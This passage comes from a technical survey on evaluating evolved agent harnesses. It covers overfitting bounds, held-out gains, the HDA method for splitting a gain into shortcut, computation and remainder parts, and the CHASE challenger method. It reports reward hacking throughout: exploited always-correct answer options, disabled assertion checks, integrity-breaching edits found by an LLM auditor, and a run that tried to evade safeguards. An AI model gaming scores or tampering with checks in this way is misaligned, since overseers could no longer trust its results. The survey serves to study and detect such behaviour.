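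The usual error is smaller than these upper limits. If 20 harnesses all had a true accuracy of 50% and their scores were independent, the best score on 35 tasks would be about 16 points too high. Real candidate harnesses share most of their code and tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so luck raises the best score by less.

### When the search reacts to the scores

The formula assumes that nobody used the tasks to write the harnesses, but a proposer writes each new harness after seeing how the earlier ones scored. Blum and Hardt picture such a search as a tree. The first harness is the root, and each possible score is a branch leading to the harness the proposer would write after seeing it. The path the search takes depends on the tasks, so the bound has to cover every harness in the tree.

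In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) measure the information in earlier results in bits. If $b$ bits are enough to describe all those results, the next step can start from at most $2^b$ different inputs. The upper bound on the chance that this step gives a misleading result is then $2^b$ times the bound for an analysis planned in advance.

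On the 24-task validation split that Ding and colleagues used for SWE-bench Verified, the limit on the error is 37 points for 20 harnesses fixed in advance. If the proposer receives only whether each candidate beat the previous best, the search could produce about a million different harnesses, and the limit rises to 60 points. If it receives the total score, which can take 25 values, the search could produce more than $10^{26}$ harnesses, and the limit exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. The number of possible harnesses is larger still on the search split, where the proposer also receives transcripts.

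The score may still be accurate without a guarantee. To inflate it badly, a search has to fit random variation in the score. For example, a contestant could submit many sets of random answers to the same yes-or-no questions, keep the sets that score above half, and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers would score well on those questions even though they came from guesses. Blum and Hardt note that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, much faster than the logarithm in the formula. But they found little overfitting when they examined submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts such competitions. A proposer that tries to repair real failures probably behaves more like those contestants than like the one submitting random answers.

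Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, extend the bound to harness optimisation. Their limit depends on how much the feedback reveals about the validation tasks, not on the harness's length. Their optimiser receives a list of the validation tasks that its latest edit fixed or broke. For their 50 validation tasks, a full list could take $3^{50}$ forms, which would raise the limit above 70 points after one round. They acknowledge that the bound is informative only when the feedback is small relative to the number of tasks.

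### Gains that shrank on new tasks

Ding and colleagues compared search gains with held-out gains in 15 combinations of optimiser, benchmark and executor, leaving out ALFWorld. The held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 combinations and less than half of it in eight. In four, the evolved harness did worse than the starting one.

Two of those four were on SWE-bench Verified, where Ding and colleagues had detected no shortcut in the winning harness. The gains on the search tasks were 8.3 and 12.5 percentage points, or four and six of the 48 tasks. Gains that small could easily come from picking the luckiest of many candidates, although an undetected shortcut is also possible.

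*EMHO* (2026), which covers agents that navigate and handle objects, reports a milder pattern. In several runs, later rounds kept or raised the search score while the held-out score levelled off or fell. The final harnesses still beat the starting ones on held-out tasks, so these searches found useful changes but ran for too many rounds.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They ran AHE, without the component that looks up existing harnesses elsewhere, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the 89-task benchmark with 28 tasks repaired. In one experiment, AHE searched and was scored on all 89 tasks. In another, it searched on 45 tasks, ten others were used to choose which harness to keep, and the remaining 34 were used to test it.

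| Executor | All 89 tasks: start | All 89 tasks: evolved | 34 held-out tasks: start | 34 held-out tasks: evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 78.6% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9% | 57.4% | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 67.6% | 69.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The average held-out gain was zero. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the edits encode task-specific shortcuts, but the scores alone only weakly support this. The gain on the full benchmark was only 2.1 points, so a held-out gain of zero is a small drop. Each model attempted the 34 test tasks twice, and the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini each amount to about one attempt in 68. Noise could hide a real gain of a few points. Ten validation tasks are also very few for choosing a harness, and a better candidate may have lost by chance. The experiment does show that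 AHE's gains on this benchmark are too small, or too closely tied to the search tasks, to appear in a test of this size.

In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with five frontier models acting as proposers on four benchmarks in a total of 180 runs. The proposer could read transcripts from a development split but saw only total scores on the validation split. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search.

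With no selection effect and equally hard splits, about 81 runs would be expected to show that pattern. The excess is too large for chance if the runs are independent, but all the runs on one benchmark share the same splits, so a slightly harder test split would produce the same pattern. Ursekar and colleagues say they cannot separate a selection effect from a harder test split, and claim only that the best visible score is optimistic.

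### Choosing by validation score

A common safeguard is to keep the harness with the best validation score instead of the best search score. Ding and colleagues tried this in 16 Meta-Harness settings, and the harness chosen by validation did better on the test set in ten and worse in six. If each setting were a coin flip, validation would win ten or more about 23% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that it helps.

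Choosing by validation score raised the mean test score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath. A small gain would be expected when the validation questions contain the same always-correct option as the search questions. LiveMath's validation split also has only 18 questions, so one lucky answer raises the validation score by 5.6 points.

Ding and colleagues also report that in 14 of the 16 settings, the held-out gain of the validation-selected harness was lower than the search gain of the search-selected one. This comparison is harsh because selection inflates the search gain, so even the best possible choice of harness would often fall short of it.

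Wang, Ge and colleagues compared the harness chosen by validation with the one from the last round of the search. On new tasks, the chosen harness scored at least as high in 15 of 18 runs, leading by up to 6.8 points, and it never trailed by more than 1.6 points. In some of those 15 runs, validation had chosen the last-round harness, so the two were the same.

Their logs also show how noisy a single validation run is. Whenever an edit changed the outcome of a validation task, they reran the task, and half of the changes did not recur. Of those that did, 148 were fixes and 134 were new failures. An optimiser that relies on single runs will often keep an edit whose apparent benefit was noise.

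### Why a random split copies the artifact

More tasks and repeated runs reduce luck, but they don't help against a pattern that runs through the whole benchmark. If a share $p$ of the population contains the pattern, a random split of $m$ tasks misses it entirely with probability

$$(1-p)^m$$

A quirk found in 2% of tasks will be absent from a 24-task validation split about 62% of the time. When it is absent, a rule that exploits it doesn't help on those tasks, and the validation score can show this. A pattern found in 30% of tasks will be absent from only about one split in 5,000. Held-out tasks are therefore good at catching rules that fit a few tasks but poor at catching those that fit many, which raise the score most.

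LiveMath is an extreme case. If 85 of its 177 questions contain the always-correct option, as the published accuracies suggest, the chance that a random 18-question validation split includes none of them is less than one in 100,000.

Researchers can instead split by task type, so that some types never appear in the search. This makes the test harder, but the held-out types still have the same format and rules as the others. The ALFWorld controller passed such a test with half of the task types left out of its search.

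### What a held-out score certifies

Let $D$ be the population of tasks that the benchmark's construction produces, and $D'$ the population that a user cares about. A random split makes the search, validation and test tasks all samples from $D$. The distance between a harness's test score and its expected reward for the user has two parts:

$$|S_{\text{test}}(H) - \mu_{D'}(H)| \le |S_{\text{test}}(H) - \mu_D(H)| + |\mu_D(H) - \mu_{D'}(H)|$$

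The first term on the right is sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality limits it to 12 points for one fixed harness on 124 tasks, and it shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. The other term is the difference between the benchmark and the user's work, and adding more tasks from $D$ does not change it.

Without further assumptions, a harness's success rates on the benchmark's task population $D$ and the user's population $D'$ can differ by as much as the total variation distance between $D$ and $D'$, which is the largest difference in the share that any set of tasks has in the two populations. The difference reaches this limit if the harness succeeds on exactly the tasks that are more common in $D$. If half of the benchmark's tasks are of a kind that the user never meets, the test score can be at least 50 points too high. Estimating the distance requires some knowledge of $D'$, which the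 held-out tasks don't provide.

The 0.8B model's harness scored 60.5% on LiveMath's test questions, and testing it on a million more questions built the same way would give a more precise figure near that. These questions include an answer option that is correct whenever it appears. If that option appeared just as often but was always wrong, the same harness would score only about 18%, which can't be seen from the overall held-out score.

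For this reason, Zhu and colleagues test gains on a changed version of the benchmark as well as on held-out tasks.

A gain can also depend on a benchmark without being a shortcut. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran their own version of Meta-Harness on Python bugs from open-source projects. The harness chosen by validation gained 5.2 points on newer Python tasks, but only 1.2 on a still newer set that was mostly in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript. It may have adapted to Python, which would be fine for a Python team. The result is fragile, though, because the last harness from the same run showed the opposite pattern, gaining 1.9 points on the Python tasks and 3.4 on the mixed set.

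### Gains that carried over

Some evolved harnesses have passed tests that a benchmark-wide shortcut should fail. The classification harness from Meta-Harness is one of the better cases. On new examples from the three datasets used in the search, it beat ACE, the best hand-designed rival, by 7.7 points. On nine other datasets, it led ACE by 2.9 points and had or shared the highest score on six. A rule that depends on how one of the original datasets was built would be unlikely to help with news topics or product reviews. The lead shrank by more than half, so part of it was probably specific to the original datasets, but a useful part remained.

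Lee and colleagues found a similar result in mathematics. Their search produced 109 programs for looking up solved problems that might help with a new one. They chose the program that did best on 250 olympiad problems with GPT-OSS-20B as the executor, then tested it on 200 problems from other collections with five executors. Accuracy averaged 4.7 points higher than with no lookup.

Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, although GPT-OSS-20B was used in the selection. Excluding that model doesn't weaken the result, since the other four gained about 5.1 points on average. The comparison with plain keyword search over the same solved problems matters more. Keyword search already gave 3.4 points, so the evolved program added only 1.3.

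VERSE itself, which lets the proposer run draft edits before submitting them and revise its own tools, produced a larger gain. Added to Meta-Harness, it beat the starting harness by 8.3 points on the Python tasks and 10.3 points on the set in five languages. These results come from a single run of the search, but the gain is large and was no smaller on the five-language set.

One successful edit in HarnessOpt-Bench shows what a general improvement can look like. The task was to find the title of a television episode in a fixed collection of documents. The starting harness's search tool returned only the first 512 words of each document, and the title was deep inside a fan blog. The blog came up dozens of times per attempt, but the executor never opened it. The proposer changed the tool to include the passage that best matched the query in each result. The starting harness failed all three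 attempts at this held-out question, and the new one succeeded on all three. The final harness contained none of the benchmark's answers, and the change should help with any collection of long documents.

How much a search can gain on held-out tasks also depends on how strong its starting harness is. Ursekar and colleagues measured gains as a share of the distance between the starting score and 100%. On Terminal-Bench, searches closed 13% of that distance on average when they began with a simple harness scoring 24%, but only 2% when they began with a stronger one scoring 38%. Weak harnesses have obvious faults, and fixing them helps on any task. Once those faults are fixed, there is less real improvement to find, and luck and shortcuts can make up more of the remaining gain.

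Changing the executor tests whether a harness's gain depends on the model used in the search. On three of the four benchmarks, every final harness kept only part of its gain when Ursekar and colleagues ran it with models that the search had not used. A harness can evidently be fitted to one model as well as to a benchmark. Changing the executor doesn't test for dataset artifacts, because an answer option that is always correct stays correct for every model.

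*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far a gain can transfer. An optimiser edited a harness for four rounds using only three tasks about making computer systems faster. The gain was largest on those tasks and carried over to other tasks in the same family and to a different model, but there was no clear gain on unrelated families. Some transfer from so few tasks is encouraging, and a broader set might have done better.

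### Adapting to one game at a time

The largest gains in Wang, Zhu and colleagues' experiments came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. They gave the agent 2,000 actions on each of 25 public games under two conditions. In one, it kept the same harness and refined its play. In the other, it could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it went. The score compares the agent's efficiency with a human's, up to 100. Rewriting raised the average from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. On five longer simulation games from another benchmark, the gains were 6.4 points with Opus and 3.9 with GPT-5.4.

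These are strong results for harness optimisation, and the budgets were equal. But the agent adapted its harness to each game while playing it, and the reported score was the best it reached during the run. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent can adapt to a given task. That is the right measure for someone who needs one hard problem solved, since they don't need the harness to work on anything else.

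Testing transfer would require a different experiment that freezes the harness written for one game and runs it on another. Some of the tools the agents wrote, such as one that compares successive frames, look general enough to help in the second game, but notes on the rules of the first would not.

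## How much of the gain comes from shortcuts, and how often they appear

A gain in a held-out score can come from a better harness, extra computation, or a shortcut that works on every split, and the score alone doesn't separate them. Ding and colleagues developed Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA) to split a gain into those three parts, and their results are the main evidence on how large the shortcut part can be. There is less evidence on how often shortcuts appear, because most published counts measure something else.

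### Splitting a gain into three parts

HDA compares the starting harness, $H_0$, with the evolved harness that scored best in the search, $\hat{H}$. An AI agent does most of the analysis by following written instructions, and a human reviewer checks two of its decisions.

The agent first uses a paired bootstrap test to check whether the gain is larger than noise. The test draws tasks at random from the search split, allowing repeats, to form a new set of the same size, then recomputes the gain. Repeating this many times shows how often the gain would disappear with a slightly different mix of tasks. Suppose an evolved harness fixes four more bugs out of 48 and loses none. A redrawn set shows no gain only if it misses all four bugs, which happens with probability $(44/48)^{48}$, or about 1.5%. If the harness instead fixes eight new bugs but loses four old ones, the net gain is the same, but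 about 15% of redrawn sets show no gain. HDA assigns no shares to a gain that fails the test.

The agent then builds a baseline, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$, by giving the starting harness as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness makes ten model calls per task and the starting harness makes one, the agent can run the starting harness ten times and combine the answers. If the evolved harness uses no extra computation, the baseline is the starting harness. In the first check, the reviewer examines how the agent measures computation, for example in calls or tokens, and how it combines the answers.

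The neutralised harness, $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$, is the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled. The agent searches the code, prompts and transcripts for shortcuts, and disables each one with the smallest change that works. In the second check, the reviewer examines the evidence for each shortcut and the change that disables it.

The scores of these four harnesses give three differences:

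$$O = S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})$$

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)$$

$$G = S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

$O$ (for overfitting) is the part of the gain that depends on detected shortcuts, $T$ is the part that test-time scaling can reproduce, and $G$ is the remainder. The three add up to the whole gain, $S(\hat{H}) - S(H_0)$, because the scores of the two constructed harnesses cancel. An error in $O$ or $T$ therefore causes an opposite error in $G$.

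The rule for combining repeated answers can change $T$ a great deal. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. Pass@5, which counts the question as solved if any attempt is right, gives 99%. The gain attributed to computation would be 8 points with the vote and 39 with pass@5. Ding and colleagues allow either rule, depending on the task. Pass@5 overstates the baseline's performance if users can't tell which of the five answers is right.

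### Thirteen bug fixes

With Qwen3-4B as the executor, the evolved SWE-bench harness with the patch-size warning fixed 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the starting harness did. The published shares of this gain, 23%, 23% and 54%, correspond to 3, 3 and 7 tasks.

| Part of the gain | Comparison | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $O$ | Evolved harness, with and without the patch-size warning | 3 | 23% |
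| $T$ | Starting harness, with and without equal computation | 3 | 23% |
| $G$ | Evolved harness without the warning, against the starting harness with equal computation | 7 | 54% |

The evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls as the starting one. To match this, Ding and colleagues raised the baseline from pass@2 to pass@3, giving it three attempts at each task instead of two. The baseline therefore used 1.5 times its original computation, which slightly favours it in the comparison. The researchers attribute the remaining seven tasks to mechanisms such as the notice that an edit changed no file.

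The significance test covers the whole gain of 13 tasks but not its parts, and three tasks is a very small number. If removing the warning had no real effect and three tasks changed outcome by chance, all three would change from success to failure one time in eight. The differences are also net figures, so a loss of three tasks could mean that five got worse and two got better. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of how harness evolution affects individual tasks, concludes that it redistributes success, causing regressions as well as gains.

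### Why $O$ is a lower bound and $G$ an upper bound

HDA can switch off only the shortcuts it detects, and only if it can do so without damaging the rest of the harness. Suppose the email harness contains the order-number rule and a second rule that recognises the closing line of the billing template, and both rules match the same twelve emails. If the agent finds only the order-number rule, switching it off changes nothing, because the other rule still sends those emails to Billing. $O$ is then zero, and the benefit of both shortcuts is counted in $G$.

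$O$ is a lower bound only if everything the agent switched off was a shortcut, which is debatable in some cases. Ding and colleagues attribute 44% of SkillOpt's gain on ALFWorld to shortcuts, but that share includes simulator rules that could count as adaptation, so it may be too high. The bound also doesn't account for noise, which can raise or lower a measured difference.

$G$ contains luck as well as any shortcuts the agent missed. HDA assigned 100% of the gain to $G$ for the two SWE-bench harnesses that did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks.

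The significance test can't prevent this because it treats the winner as the only candidate. Suppose a search tries 20 rewrites that are no better than the starting harness, and each changes the outcome of eight tasks at random. The best of the 20 would gain about five tasks on average. The two harnesses that failed on held-out tasks had gained four and six tasks in the search. The Meta-Harness runs for two weaker executors gained 13 and 16, and those harnesses did improve on held-out tasks. A $G$ of 100% means that the analysis found no other explanation for the gain, but the gain still may not last.

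### Results from 25 settings

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 settings, each a combination of an optimiser, a benchmark and an executor. Sixteen used Meta-Harness, six used SkillOpt and three used AHE. Gains were significant in 21 settings. Of the other four, two had no gain and two had changes of less than half a point on CREATE.

Across the 21 significant gains, shortcuts account for 54% on average and extra computation for 14%. Together they exceed half of the gain in 14 settings. Averaging the published shares separately for each benchmark gives a very different picture:

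| Benchmark | Significant gains | Average $O$ | Average $T$ | Average $G$ | Settings where $O$ and $T$ exceed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% | 5 |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% | 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% | 0 |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2 |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% | 14 |

(The SWE-bench shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Shortcuts explain nearly all of the gain on ALFWorld and LiveMath and almost none on SWE-bench and CREATE, so no single benchmark has a shortcut share near the overall average of 54%. That average depends mainly on how many settings come from each pair of benchmarks. It would be 40% without LiveMath, 3% with only SWE-bench and CREATE, and 44% if each benchmark had equal weight.

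The 21 settings are also far from independent. All seven LiveMath settings use questions with the same always-correct option, and all six ALFWorld settings use games with the same templates and rules. Differences between benchmarks account for 88% of the variation in $O$ across the settings. For estimating how common shortcuts are in general, the effective sample size is therefore closer to four than to 21. Ding and colleagues chose the four benchmarks to cover different kinds of task, not at random. Even if the benchmarks were a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the average shortcut share would cover everything from 0% to 100%.

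The average also gives small and large gains the same weight. Eighteen of the 21 settings measure accuracy or success rates, so their gains can be added in percentage points. Shortcuts account for about 80% of that total, compared with 63% when each of the 18 settings counts equally. The largest gains were mostly shortcuts, with the two ALFWorld programs at the extreme, rising from 0% to 100% without calling the model. There is good reason to check unusually large gains first when a benchmark has a rigid format.

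The results don't show that one optimiser is more prone to shortcuts than another. Meta-Harness and SkillOpt were both tested with the same small executor on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark and executor | Shortcut share with Meta-Harness | Shortcut share with SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 93% | 44% |
| LiveMath, Qwen3.5-4B | 78% | 88% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3-4B | 23% | 0% |

SkillOpt has the lower share in two of the three comparisons, possibly because it can edit only a document of advice, which would make some shortcuts harder to write. It has the higher share on LiveMath, where one sentence of advice can state the shortcut. Three comparisons are too few to tell whether this restriction lowers the share.

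### When computation explains the gain

Extra computation is the main explanation for the gain on CREATE. In *CREATE*, Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) ask models to find as many strong and varied connections between two things as they can. One question is how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A good answer is that Vettel drove for the Toro Rosso team, as did Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner. The benchmark has 931 questions like this, about subjects such as films, public figures and genes.

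The score, called creative utility, adds up the value of all the connections in an answer. With the connections $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in the order that gives the highest total, it is

$$s = \sum_i \gamma^{\,i-1} f(u_i)\, d_i$$

The function $f(u_i)$ is the quality of a connection, which depends on its weakest link. A link counts for more if few other people or things share it, and a connection with a false link has a quality of zero. The factor $d_i$ measures how different the connection is from the most similar one earlier in the list, from 0 for a repeat to 1 for something new. The number $\gamma$ is the reader's patience with long lists, and a value of 1 means that later connections count as much as earlier ones.

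Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the first connection has a quality of 4, which gives 4 points. A second connection with a quality of 3 and a difference of 0.5 adds 1.5 points. Repeated or false connections add nothing, so calling the model again can raise the score but never lower it.

Wadhwa and colleagues saw this effect when they tried four ways of getting more creative answers. Running the same prompt several times and pooling the results scored highest, and asking the model again for something different also worked well. Both methods use much more computation than a single call. Adding an instruction to be creative made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest of the models tested, partly because it tended to avoid answers that might be false.

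The optimisers found the same strategy. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, Meta-Harness wrote a program that calls the model 20 times per question. The first six calls use different prompts, and the other fourteen ask for further variety. Creative utility rose by 37.9 points, and the starting harness achieved 49% of that gain when given the same amount of computation. The varied prompts may explain much of the rest. Wadhwa and colleagues found that models gave more distinct connections when told to depart from their earlier answers than when they were run again without that instruction.

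For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the evolved harness gained 7.5 points, but the starting harness gained even more when it was run more often to use the same amount of computation. $G$ is therefore negative. The published percentages don't show this because Ding and colleagues cap $O$ at 100%, cap $T$ at whatever share is left, and assign the rest to $G$. They therefore report this setting as 100% computation and 0% remainder.

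AHE's harness for Claude Opus 4.8 makes the model keep working if its answer has fewer than five connections. The average number of calls per question rose from 1.04 to 2.46, and the score rose by 6.9 points. Computation explains 75% of that gain. This estimate may be slightly too high because the baseline used for it made three calls per question, about a fifth more than the evolved harness. SkillOpt can't add calls, and neither of its two searches on CREATE produced a significant gain.

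A similar comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was even less favourable to harness evolution. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave several methods five attempts per task, in one condition without access to the tests that mark the answers. Averaged over three models, the starting harness solved 68.2% of the tasks in a single attempt. When each model made five attempts and chose the one it thought best, the average rose to 72.3%. After five rounds of harness evolution, it was 67.4%.

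With access to the tests, five attempts using the unchanged harness solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% for five attempts made while the harness was evolving. Evolving the harness therefore made the attempts slightly less productive, although each model had only two runs.

An equal budget can be unfair to harness evolution because the search has to happen only once. An evolved harness could handle thousands of tasks with one attempt each, while repeated sampling needs five attempts on every task. HDA avoids this problem by matching only the budget for running the finished harness. But needing fewer attempts matters only if the evolved harness is better, and in the condition without tests it did slightly worse than the starting harness in a single attempt.

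### Removing the pattern from the benchmark

Unlike HDA, which removes shortcuts from the harness, Zhu and colleagues remove the pattern from the benchmark. To test their approach on known shortcuts, they built Syn-Ledger, a set of 320 artificial accounting tasks with planted shortcuts, and a version without them.

On 208 tasks not used in the search, the optimiser HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points over the starting harness. Its gain fell to 3.0 points without the planted shortcuts, so about 74% of the original gain depended on them. The 95% interval for this 8.7-point loss is 2.4 to 14.9 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a loss of zero is unlikely. Meta-Harness and HarnessCompass had no clear gain even with the shortcuts present, so there was no gain to attribute to them.

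Both methods miss shortcuts that the starting harness already uses. The starting harness scored 81.9% on the original Syn-Ledger tasks and only 15.2% without the planted shortcuts. Some of that drop may be because the second version is harder, but the executor was probably already relying on the pattern before any search began. HDA explains only the difference between the starting and evolved harnesses, so a benchmark could have a shortcut share of 0% and still give a very misleading score.

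In Zhu and colleagues' small test on SWE-Bench Pro, changing the format removed 56% of HarnessEvolve's gain, far more than the 5% that HDA attributes to shortcuts on SWE-bench Verified. The figures measure different things, because a useful mechanism that breaks when the format changes counts towards the 56% but would not count as a shortcut under HDA.

### How often auditors flag an edit

We can't work out how often a proposer writes shortcuts from the share of a gain they account for. Wang, Zhang and Shao come closest to counting them in their audit of published self-improvement runs. A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, compared the code before and after each iteration and reported any edit that seemed to compromise the integrity of the process.

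| System | What it changes | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The design of an agent, written as code | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the procedure that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents that rewrite their own code | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | Files and settings in a research workspace | 29.6% | 0.31 |
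| AFlow | Workflows of model calls | 18.3% | 0.18 |

The audit looks for breaches of the seven obligations in the tampering taxonomy, so these rates are not shortcut rates. Most of the obligations have little to do with benchmark patterns. For example, an edit can breach provenance by linking a result to the wrong version of an agent, or completeness by leaving out some required results. An edit can count as a breach whether or not it raised the score, and a real shortcut need not breach any of the obligations.

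In AFlow, 48% of the findings concerned provenance, while in HyperAgents half concerned procedural integrity, meaning that an edit departed from the procedure for computing or deciding something. These breakdowns are less reliable than the overall counts, because in a test the auditor identified the right obligation for only 46% of the tampered edits.

For that test, Wang, Zhang and Shao had a stronger model insert pairs of edits into real harness changes. Each pair had one harmful and one harmless edit, in the same place and with a similar apparent purpose. GPT 5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% but wrongly flagged 9.3%, and cost about 30 times as much to run.

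Those error rates apply to single edits, while the table counts whole iterations, which can contain many edits. If each harmless edit has a 6.3% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm among $n$ harmless edits is

$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^n$$

With three edits, this is 18%, the same as AFlow's entire rate. With ten, it is 48%. The real rate of false alarms is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test resembled tampering and most ordinary edits don't. There is also no simple way to correct the published rates. A standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed rate and divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. For ADAS, it gives

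$$\frac{84.6 - 6.3}{74.9 - 6.3} = 1.14$$

A rate of 114% is impossible, so error rates for edits can't be applied to iterations. The high figures for ADAS, HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine still suggest that integrity problems were common in those runs, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

Many of the flagged edits stayed in the code. The final best agents averaged 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and some findings dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. A search that builds each agent on an earlier one will keep any edit that nothing removes, and the audit doesn't compare how long flagged and harmless edits last, so these results don't show that selection favours tampering.

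### Other counts

Reported rates of cheating by agents vary widely. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking, where the agent raises its score without doing the intended work, in 314 of 456 task attempts (69%). Hamin and Edelman found disabled assertion checks in at least 0.2% of attempts. The two studies used different tasks and looked for different behaviour, so neither figure is a general rate. Both also count single attempts, whereas one shortcut in a harness could affect thousands of them.

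Cheating can become less common during a search for better harnesses. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured reward hacking on KernelBench, where agents write faster code for graphics processors. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% and 32% for two later agents from the same search. An agent designed by people had a rate of 39%. The search had not used these tasks to select agents, so the decline was a side effect. It isn't clear which of the many changes caused it.

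*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains on unseen tasks but doesn't split them by cause. Nine models each tried to improve a harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using 160 validation tasks, and the resulting harnesses were scored on 448 others. The best of them, by GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score from 29.7 to 46.3. About four-fifths of that gain came from web research tasks. The starting harness had little more than a shell for running commands, and GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching the web and reading pages, which should also help with research outside the benchmark.

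Other parts of the harness are harder to judge. It chooses a prompt by task type, and even treats two office benchmarks separately. The unseen tasks came from the same five benchmarks as the validation tasks, so the final score doesn't measure whether this sorting would help with office work outside them. Huang and colleagues audited every run for leaked answers and attempts to hide them, but that audit wouldn't catch a prompt written for one benchmark's format. They found attempts to evade the safeguards in only one run, by MiniMax M3.

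Some papers describe shortcuts without reporting what share of searches take them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one user's experiment, AlphaEvolve created a new kind of list and redefined its "length". In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search for a harness that writes secure code raised the score on its 30 search tasks from 46.7% for the starting harness to 100%, through what the paper classes as reward hacking.

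### What nobody has measured

No study has estimated how often harness optimisers write shortcuts across a representative sample of benchmarks. Researchers would have to choose the benchmarks before knowing whether they contain an exploitable pattern, and separately count the shortcuts that proposers suggest and those that the search keeps. The two counts would help show whether shortcuts arise because proposers often suggest them or because the scoring rewards them.

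Nobody has tested HDA's accuracy the way Wang, Zhang and Shao tested their auditor's. Researchers could plant known shortcuts and similar-looking legitimate rules in evolved harnesses, then count how many the agent and its reviewer classify correctly. Without such a test, it is unclear how far $O$ falls below the true shortcut share, or how often it includes legitimate adaptation.

Ding and colleagues report one winning harness for each setting, so it is also unknown how much the results would change if someone repeated the same search. Ten searches with the same optimiser, executor and LiveMath questions might all find the always-correct option, or only six might. For ALFWorld, repeated searches would show whether proposers regularly replace a weak model with a script or did so in only a few runs.

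These figures all come from public benchmarks and research systems. Companies also tune harnesses on private test sets, which are often smaller and may come from a single template or department. Private tests are less likely to be in a proposer's training data, which would reduce one source of shortcuts, but fewer people have checked these tests for patterns. No published count shows which effect is larger.

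## Ways to find and prevent shortcuts

Developers can look for shortcuts without knowing how common they are. They can read the finished harness, test it in a changed format, restrict the search that produces it, or repair the benchmark.

### Reading the harness

The LiveMath branch is easy to spot in code, as Lee and colleagues would expect, because it is a single line that names an answer option, which any reader would question.

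Reading a harness is less useful when several rules work together. On OfficeQA, one round of editing produced the harness that told the executor to keep a unit for every operand. Zhu and colleagues list changes in four places: general reminders, advice about numbers, a looser search query, and new entries in a file of control rules. Two of those entries reserve some document reads and stop the search once the evidence is complete. The program that runs the harness never executes them, but it copies the file into the executor's instructions, so the model still reads them. A reviewer who traced only the code would dismiss both entries as unused, although one may encourage the model to stop early.

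A reviewer can't tell by reading alone which of the four changes made this harness sensitive to format. Testing every combination would mean running 16 versions at 98 attempts each, or 1,568 attempts per format. Switching off one change at a time takes fewer attempts, but it misses a rule's effect when another rule still produces the same effect. Harness-Delta Attribution has the same weakness.

### How CHASE works

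CHASE, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, looks for such dependence by experiment. It adds a second coding agent, the challenger, which may edit the benchmark's format but not the harness. On OfficeQA, each round went as follows:

1. The proposer studies 49 questions and writes three candidate harnesses. One changes structural parts such as search settings, one changes the advice, and one combines the two.
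2. CHASE scores these candidates, the current harness and the starting harness in the original format and in every format stored in an archive. It discards any harness whose gain falls by more than five points in an archived format, then keeps the highest scorer in the original format.
3. The challenger studies the chosen harness on 49 other questions and writes eight format changes meant to remove its gain.
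4. A program rejects invalid changes and duplicates. It picks two of the rest, runs both on the challenger's questions, and keeps the one that removes more of the gain.
5. With the code of that change now fixed, CHASE measures its effect on 24 new questions. If the gain falls by at least 7.5 points, the change joins the archive and limits what the proposer can do in later rounds.

The validity checks in step 4 compare questions and answers. They also check that a change does not refer to any particular question, answer or split, and that it produces the same result every time it runs.

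The measure of lost gain extends the earlier comparison with a neutral benchmark to any format change $b$:

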